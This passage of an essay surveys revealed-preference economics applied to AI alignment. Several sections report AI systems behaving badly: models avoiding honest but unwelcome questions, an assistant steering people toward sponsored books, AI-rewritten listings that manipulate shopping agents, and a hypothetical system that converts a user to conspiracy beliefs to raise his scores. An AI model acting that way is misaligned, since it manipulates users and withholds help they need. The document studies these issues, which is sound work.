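An agent that always spent 90% of her money on coffee would pass GARP, because a utility function with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fits all its purchases. At the original prices, it would bring her 45 cups and 2 boxes. She would like these only as much as what she could buy for herself with $47. Conversely, an agent that exactly copied an inconsistent person would fail GARP.

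### Are language models coherent?

In 2023 Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide budgets in questions about risk, time, sharing money and food. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. This result is now mainly of historical interest. The experiment used relatively few budgets and only two goods per question, and an agent can score 1 by spending half of every budget on each good.

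Later tests gave more mixed results. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that assigning a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. Developers usually give shopping agents a role, so a model that scores high on consistency without one may be less consistent as a shopping agent.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measures the preferences that models show when they are given none to follow. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, then picks one at random, with probabilities given by the logit formula, in which the scores serve as utilities. Economists must infer a person's utilities from her choices, but they can read a model's scores directly if its developer has published its weights.

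Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments, each described by its average return and its risk, and to answer with a single symbol. The models ranked the investments with almost perfect consistency. All twelve were risk averse, but to different degrees, so a saver who lets a model decide will get a portfolio that depends on which company's model she uses.

The strength of the models' preferences was less stable than their ranking of the investments. Moving an investment elsewhere on the menu could change its score, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. These shifts affected a model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. The models answered with one symbol, which left no room for reasoning, so a model that reasons before it answers might do better.

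Models also have consistent preferences about their own work. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models made choices with fewer cycles. But nearly all the models avoided requests to recommend products, and all of them avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, even though a user may need that answer. The experiment shows that a model can become more coherent without sharing its users' preferences, but it does not show that models do the avoided tasks badly when they have no alternative.

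### Training on contradictions

Andrews proposes using the axioms of rational choice both to evaluate models and to train them. A program generates budgets with varying prices, prompts the model to spend them and calculates the CCEI of its choices. In training, the model receives a penalty of 1 − CCEI. Drawing the prices at random avoids exact ties, which can leave a violation undetected by the CCEI.

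The method needs no human labels, and a model can answer thousands of questions about many goods, which no volunteer would do. The test is also complete. By Afriat's theorem, if a model's choices pass GARP, no other test of the same choices can show that it isn't maximising a utility function. Andrews would put the same problem to the model in several wordings and count any contradiction between its answers, so the penalty would also cover framing effects.

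A similar penalty applies to inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If it bought both, it would pay $1.20 for a certain return of $1. The penalty increases with the loss that a trader could guarantee the model would make in this way. A third test checks whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can together explain a model's choices under uncertainty.

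Andrews does not report training a language model on these penalties, and warns that they could not be its only goal. A perfectly coherent model has well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function, but both "could be terrible". The agent that spends 90% of the lunch customer's money on coffee would receive no penalty.

### The user's preferences and the agent's own

*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) models an agent's choices as a mixture in order to find out whose preferences the agent follows. With probability α, the agent chooses as the user would, and otherwise it follows its own utility function. Both kinds of choice obey Luce's rule, each with its own set of weights. Suleymanov calls α the agent's *compliance* and the similarity between the two sets of weights its *alignment*.

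Suppose the user gives three options weights of 6, 3 and 1, the agent's own weights are 1, 3 and 6, and compliance is 80%:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own choices | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Agent acting on its own weights | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| What the agent actually chooses | 50% | 30% | 20% |

If only the first two options are available, the user would pick the first 67% of the time, and the agent acting on its own weights would pick it 25% of the time. The mixture picks it 58.3% of the time, so its odds over the second option are 1.40. Adding the third option raises those odds to 50 to 30, or 1.67.

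Under Luce's rule, adding the third option should not change these odds. The odds within each part of the mixture stay the same, at 2 to 1 for the user and 1 to 3 for the agent. But the third option attracts most of the choices the agent makes for itself and few of those it makes for the user, so the user's preferences account for 90% of the remaining choices between the first two options, up from 80%.

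If we can also see the user's own choices, we can work out both the compliance, α, and the agent's weights. We guess α, subtract that share of the user's choices from the agent's, and check whether the remainder follows Luce's rule. With a guess of 50%, the remaining odds of the first option over the second are 1 to 1 on the short menu and 4 to 3 on the long one, so the guess is wrong. Only a guess of 80% makes the odds the same on both menus, at 1 to 3.

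If we see only the agent's choices, we can usually recover both sets of weights when there are at least four options, but we can't tell which set is the user's and which is the agent's. An agent that follows its user 80% of the time makes the same choices as one that follows her 20% of the time with the two sets of weights swapped. We can therefore work out how much the user and the agent disagree, but not whose preferences the agent follows more often.

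If an agent always chooses with the same probabilities as the user, researchers cannot tell, even in the laboratory, whether it shares her preferences or has quite different ones and complies fully. The difference matters if compliance later falls. In the example, a drop from 100% to 80% doubles how often the user gets the option she likes least, whereas an agent that shares her preferences would keep choosing as before.

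Suleymanov proves theorems and illustrates them with constructed examples, and applying them to real agents will be harder. The odds between two options can also change because a third resembles one of them, as with the red and blue buses, and Buchanan and Foster found such changes in models that had no user to follow. The theory offers a check, since every pair of menus that reveals a mixture must give the same estimate of compliance. If the estimates disagree, the choices do not come from a mixture of two Luce rules.

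### Showing or telling

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared agents with the people they were choosing for. In their experiment, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent and then chose between 13 new pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make the same new choices, using different information about each person:

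| Information about the person | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

A standard expected-utility model with logit noise, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75%. Most of the agreement therefore came from what people have in common, and knowing the individual added at most ten percentage points. People's own inconsistency, which no agent could predict, probably explains some of the remaining mismatches.

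As few as two well-chosen earlier choices were as useful as the instructions. Writing the instructions seems to be the hard part, because when Claude wrote them from a person's choices, an agent that followed them matched 73% of that person's choices. The gap between agents given choices and agents given instructions was largest for people who often violated expected utility in the way Allais described, perhaps because their preferences take more words to explain.

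People were also poor judges of which agent suited them. Among those for whom one agent did better than the other, 56% chose the better one to decide for them, which is not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance.

### Dividing up a day

A match rate measures how often an agent agrees with people, but not which trade-offs it gets wrong. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the trade-offs themselves from survey data on how 4,307 Americans divided a 24-hour day. Its model is the lunch customer's problem with minutes in place of dollars, so each activity's share of the day equals its share of the total weight. On average, people spent 578 of the 1,440 minutes on sleep and personal care and 247 on work, which gives these activities weights of about 0.40 and 0.17.

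The weights can vary with age, sex, race, education, earnings and marital status. Qi and colleagues asked five language models to plan each person's day from a description of that person, then estimated weights from the plans in the same way. They compared how the weights varied in the two sets of estimates, scoring the match from −1 (opposite patterns) to 1 (the same pattern). Claude 3.7 came closest overall, scoring 0.78 for work, while Qwen-2.5 had negative scores for work, leisure and sleep. Developers have since replaced these models.

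Apart from groups too small to analyse, the largest gaps concerned Black and married people. Black respondents spent more time on leisure, relative to other activities, than white respondents did. All five models estimated the opposite, though not always by a clear margin. The result for married people is harder to interpret because the prompt that Qi and colleagues print gives a person's sex, age, race, education and income but not their marital status, so the models may not have had that information.

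The survey also records what people did, which may not be what they wanted, since employers set many people's hours. Because the comparison is between groups, a model could score well and still plan a particular user's day badly.

### The price of a missed diagnosis

Some decisions require weighing one kind of error against another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, recover these trade-offs from LLMs' medical decisions. They ask an LLM for the probability that a patient has a disease, and separately ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then fit a logit model to find the weights on each kind of error that best explain the LLM's decisions.

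Suppose a model diagnoses the disease whenever it estimates the probability to be above 20%, and never defers. At exactly 20%, the two errors must have the same expected loss, so a missed case must be four times as bad as a false alarm (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). This calculation requires knowing the model's actual probability estimate. If that estimate were really 50% at the threshold, the same decisions would imply that the two errors were equally bad. The herbal drops raised the same problem, because a purchase revealed only the product of a value and a belief. Yamin and colleagues rely on the probabilities that models state, but their results changed little when they asked for the probabilities in other ways or added noise.

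They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models' decisions were fairly, but far from perfectly, consistent with the weights on missed cases and false alarms inferred from those decisions. However, all the models did poorly at describing their own trade-offs and at adopting different ones on request. So a doctor who tells a model that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm can't assume it will decide that way, even if it replies that it will. To check, she would have to estimate the weights again from its new decisions.

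### What shopping agents buy

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what drives an AI agent's purchases. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a typical person with no particular requirements. The researchers ran 500 trials for each of eight kinds of product, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". Because the variation was random, they could estimate each feature's causal effect by fitting a logit model to the purchases.

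The agents preferred cheaper and better-rated products and penalised sponsored ones, but position also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to buy a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference, and the effect persisted when the agents received a plain list instead of a web page.

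The models also bought different things. Claude chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the imaginary shopper had no tastes. Missing a better deal is a clearer failure. When products were identical except for small differences in price, GPT-4.1 failed to buy the cheapest about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a different one 28.7% of the time. Larger differences led to fewer errors. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but an update to Gemini during the study only moved its position bias from the bottom row to the top.

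Sellers can take advantage of such habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents, and one round of rewriting significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments.

An assistant can also influence the person it is supposed to help. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. An AI that actively promoted sponsored e-books led far more people to choose them than placement in search results did. When people could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, those the AI had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it. Because a dollar is a small temptation, this is weak evidence that they got books they wanted.

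### Reading users' tastes from agents' purchases

Delegation also affects what companies can learn from purchases. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, imagines two customers whose agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. Both agents have chosen perfectly, but the hotel cannot tell from the bookings whether to invest in soundproofing or transport. It would have the same problem if the customers had booked for themselves, but a customer who uses an agent may already have told it what she wants, and a record of the purchase alone omits her explanation.

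Gupta tested this with simulated customers, whose preferences the agents received as numbers. Logs of the agents' choices did not show which of the possible investments customers would value more in any of nine comparisons. A simple program's record of the preferences given to the agents did show this in seven of the nine.

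## Should AI aim to satisfy preferences?

Suppose a shopping agent has the lunch customer's exact utility function and always buys the bundle she ranks highest. It avoids every error the earlier sections described. But philosophers disagree about whether getting what she prefers makes her better off.

### Welfare as getting what you want

A person's *well-being* is what is good for her in itself, rather than as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into three groups. Hedonists identify well-being with pleasure. Objective-list theorists identify it with goods such as friendship or health, whether or not the person wants them. Desire theorists hold that how well someone's life goes depends entirely on whether her desires are fulfilled, and *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) argues for this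 view.

When economists stopped defining utility as pleasure, many moved from the first view to the third. According to Heathwood's *Desire-fulfillment theory*, later welfare economists equated welfare with satisfying preferences. Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

The main argument for aiming to satisfy preferences is that it respects people's own judgement. A customer knows more about her life than an official or a software company does, and it would be paternalistic for them to overrule her choice of lunch for her own good. This aim also suits AI developers, who can serve people with very different ideas of a good life without choosing between those ideas. In addition, what people choose and say provides evidence of their preferences.

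### Four objections

People often adjust what they want to what they think they can get. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up in better circumstances. For example, a woman whose employers have always passed her over for promotion might ask an AI careers adviser only for a secure, badly paid job. If the adviser just finds her one, it satisfies her preference and helps to keep her poor. A desire theorist can reply that the adviser should also tell her about better jobs, since she may then want one. If she still doesn't, the adviser must either accept her preference or overrule someone who has rarely had a say in her own career.

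Other preferences rest on mistakes. A man who buys useless herbal drops for his cold gets the drops he wanted but does not get better. This objection is easier to answer, because he wants the drops only as a means to getting well, and the theory can be restricted to what people want for its own sake. But that restriction does not deal with the case of someone who wants a certain career for its own sake and would hate it once she had it.

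Some people want to control other people's private lives, or to see them suffer. Gabriel objects that an AI system that automatically counts such preferences may restrict the freedom or happiness of the people they concern. Desire theorists can answer that their theory is about what is good for a person, not what anyone should be allowed to do. Some also exclude antisocial desires from the theory. Either way, an AI developer needs a moral standard in addition to the user's preferences.

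The last objection concerns duty. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists the three motives Sen distinguished in *Rational fools* as self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A woman might give up her lunch hour to help a friend for any of these motives. If she expects a favour in return, she acts from self-interest. If her friend's distress upsets her and helping makes her feel better, she acts from sympathy. If she would be happier eating her lunch but thinks she ought to help, she acts from commitment.

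Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, reports that Sen later accepted that standard economic theory has room for sympathy. Peacock thinks this view overlooks part of Sen's original idea. Commitment is harder to fit into the theory because it can make a person worse off. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, adds that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others.

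Economists can reply by defining preferences broadly enough to include duties. A utility function can then still describe the woman's choice, but it no longer measures her welfare. Sen complained that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes him as saying that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". An assistant that confused the woman's choice with her welfare would conclude that missing lunch was good for her, while one that considered only her welfare might advise her to let her friend down.

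### Preferences nobody has yet

The usual solution is to count only the preferences a person would have if she were rational and knew the relevant facts. This solves the problem with the herbal drops. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* describes two other versions. One gives priority to desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. The other counts only desires about one's life as a whole or large parts of it.

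However, nobody can observe informed preferences directly. Suppose the lunch customer would switch to noodles if she knew everything about how her fish was caught. A developer could not learn this from her receipts alone. The developer could tell her some of the facts and see what she then chose, but would have to decide which facts were relevant and when she knew enough. Gabriel says that an approach which filters observed preferences in this way is "no longer strictly empiricist". *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* responds to doubts about whether informed preferences exist, whether anyone can reconstruct them, and whether they matter if so.

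The repair also brings back the risk of paternalism. Qizilbash warns in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* that stricter tests for adapted desires encourage policies that override what people want. The woman with low expectations might pass a test of factual knowledge, because she knows better jobs exist. If we make the test strict enough to exclude her preference, we are close to deciding for her what she should want.

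Being informed doesn't make people kind or prudent either. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can have full information, reason soundly and still pursue any aim, including harming themselves or others. Some philosophers respond that rationality also requires worthwhile aims, so devoting one's life to counting blades of grass would be irrational. But they disagree about which aims are worthwhile.

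### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel compares informed preferences with five other things an AI system could aim at:

| Target | What the system does | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it | It may take her too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | She may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | They may be harmful or adapted, and say little about rare emergencies |
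| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | They are hard to observe and may still be harmful |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Serving them may wrong other people |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

An AI system that follows instructions literally fails in the way King Midas's wish did, when everything he touched turned to gold. Aiming to serve people's interests is better, because most people agree that health, security, education and friendship are good for us. But stealing can be in a person's interest, and that does not entitle her to steal or to have an AI system steal for her.

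Gabriel prefers to align AI with values, partly because a moral principle can combine several of the other targets. For example, a system could follow its user's wishes unless doing so would harm someone else. He does not think developers need to discover the true moral theory first. He thinks it is harder to find a fair way of choosing principles among people who will go on disagreeing. His proposal gives up some of the appeal of preferences, since a record of someone's choices is much easier to obtain than a fair agreement about morality.

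### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most work on aligning AI rests on two or more of these assumptions, which they call "preferentist":

- People's behaviour approximately maximises a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
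- An AI system with one user should satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people may not maximise utility even when they make no mistakes, because some of their values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common scale on which to weigh them. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and a comfortable life in a country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two or call them equal, like the person who could not compare the pyramids with the panda. A utility function, however, must assign one option a higher value or both the same value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model her as judging the options by each of her values, weighing those values against each other where she can, and leaving the options unranked where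 she can't.

An economist might object that such gaps make her irrational because a trader could exploit them. Let A be her life in the democracy, A− the same life with $100 less, and B the comfortable life without freedom. She prefers A to A− but cannot compare either with B. She might therefore swap A for B and later B for A−, and end up $100 poorer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following Thornley and Petersen, reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A, she refuses A−. If this reply works, rational agents need not have complete preferences, so they need not maximise expected utility. Her preferences are still incomplete under this rule, although a defender of completeness could point out that in these trades she behaves just like someone who ranks A and B equally, above A−. If she had started with B, the rule would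 have let her take A−, which that person would have refused. The rule protects her by making her choices depend on what she has already given up.

They also argue that maximising utility exactly is often impractical, as it can be for a consumer, and that we learn little about something by calling it a utility maximiser. Even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. To predict what an AI system will do, we need to know how its developers trained it or what its utility function contains.

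Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more limited case against serving one user's preferences. They accept that a single score can work for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. But an assistant that works across many parts of a user's life, and seeks the highest total score over all her requests, has an incentive to persuade her to ask for things that are easy to provide. One remedy would be a system with complete preferences within each task and none between tasks, but they say it is unclear how to build one at scale.

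They also reject combined preferences for reasons other than the voting problems described earlier. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but still think on reflection that authors should be able to refuse permission. A single AI system that planned for all of humanity would also need to do an impossible amount of calculation, and it would give enormous power to whoever built it.

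### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards for its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit when it is unsure what its user wants, and inform her about a hard choice without steering her. It should also put her lasting values ahead of a passing request when they conflict, and refuse to help her hurt others.

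They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. A rater who marks one answer as less harmful is applying a standard, and she might enjoy the other answer more. Her judgement is evidence about what counts as harmful, not a preference for the system to satisfy.

People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers can often use standards people *would* agree on, that people can run separate systems when nobody else is affected, and that agreeing on rules is easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome. The last point is persuasive. But the agreement people would reach under fair conditions is as hard to observe as the preferences they would have with full information. An assistant also still has to learn what its user wants before it can help her well, so most of the methods in earlier sections remain necessary.

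In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to recording people's values as a preference ranking, because a ranking contains no reasons. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Written principles can leave too much open to interpretation. An assistant told to "be helpful" could respond to a student's take-home exam by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

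Edelman and colleagues call for *thick models of value*, which would record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values. One existing method is to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would consider when choosing their words, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive. If the interviewer asked for a preference instead, people might give opposite answers, and if asked for a principle, they might offer a slogan such as "pro-life".

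This can uncover agreement that a vote would hide, though two people who both value kindness may still disagree about the advice. Edelman and colleagues say their approach limits the form that values can take but not their content. That distinction is hard to maintain, because one version would exclude acquiring wealth as only a means to other things, and some people seem to want wealth for itself. They acknowledge that the proposal is mostly theoretical so far.

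### When AI changes what people want

All these targets become harder to define if an AI system can change what its user wants. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a cheap, always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes terrible withdrawal pains. An addict would strongly desire it every day and could always satisfy that desire. If welfare is the number of satisfied desires, addiction improves her life, which is hard to believe.

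An AI system could discover a similar strategy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure also turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. Bob's total is positive from the third exposure onwards, so a system that adds up his scores as he gives them does better by converting him than by leaving him alone.

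Whether this is good for Bob depends on whether we judge by his original preferences or his later ones. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. Each has a valid utility function, and no policy is best under both. Carroll and colleagues note that describing Bob's state of mind in more detail does not help, because someone still has to choose which of his evaluations counts. If the same numbers described a man who hated classical music until he learned to follow it, many people would approve of the influence. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so we cannot use it to decide which change is an improvement.

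Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each:

- Relying on a person's original preferences can lock her into them. It can also make her miserable, as with a man who longs to be a poet and would hate the life once he had it.
- Relying on her final preferences gives the system a free hand to change her, as long as she approves afterwards. They think ordinary RLHF comes close to this, because raters judge an answer after reading it.
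- Planning only one step ahead rules out slow manipulation but not clickbait, which works immediately and costs the user's trust later.
- Allowing only policies that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as inaction is safe, but in Bob's case inaction is the only one left.

Of the other four, one forbids any influence on her preferences, one relies on how her preferences would have changed without the system, one judges each moment by her preferences at that moment, and one picks a single set of preferences as correct. Picking one set works if the choice is right, but we were trying to avoid making that choice.

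Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that it is a mistake to look for an objective that avoids influencing people's preferences, since any system people use regularly will shape what they want. As evidence that this happens at scale, they cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the news feed shifted the emotions people expressed, though this evidence is only indirect because expressed emotions are not preferences. They would let a system pursue an estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. For instance, it should not set her momentary wants against her long-term commitments, and she should endorse the result when she looks back.

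Looking back is a weak safeguard by itself, because the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. Those limits seem to provide most of the protection in Bob's case, and setting them means deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate.

Values also change for reasons other than AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that they shift between generations and when circumstances change suddenly. A system that keeps to a fixed target may serve a society's old values long after most people have abandoned them.

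### What could a person coherently value?

Critics have long said that utility functions suit machines better than people. The forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* argues that we want an AI system to have stable and predictable preferences, whereas people change their values and can end up torn when they deliberate.

Defenders of utility theory can accept all of this. They say the theory describes what a person could coherently value on reflection, and was never a good account of how people behave. Prospect theory predicts many choices better, but defenders say the wording of a question ought not to decide what we want. Arguments for expected utility, such as the money pump, are reasons to be consistent, and Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people often revise their choices when they see that they have broken an axiom. Defenders add that no assistant can fully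 satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway, so little is lost by approximating them with consistent ones.

How much is lost depends on which preferences the approximation keeps. A parent may sometimes want a break from her children and never tire of chocolate. Her liking for chocolate is more consistent, but an assistant that prioritized it for that reason would badly misunderstand her. Preferences can also be made coherent in many ways, as the two prices for the mug showed. Someone who cannot rank freedom against security may still be unable to after careful thought.

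The defence is therefore strongest as an account of what careful reflection should avoid, such as paying to return to where one started. It does not establish where reflection should end. An AI system could help people think through their preferences, but Kanwal and Tran point out that asking someone what she wants can change the answer. A system that guided the reflection would need limits on its influence for the same reason as the system that converted Bob.
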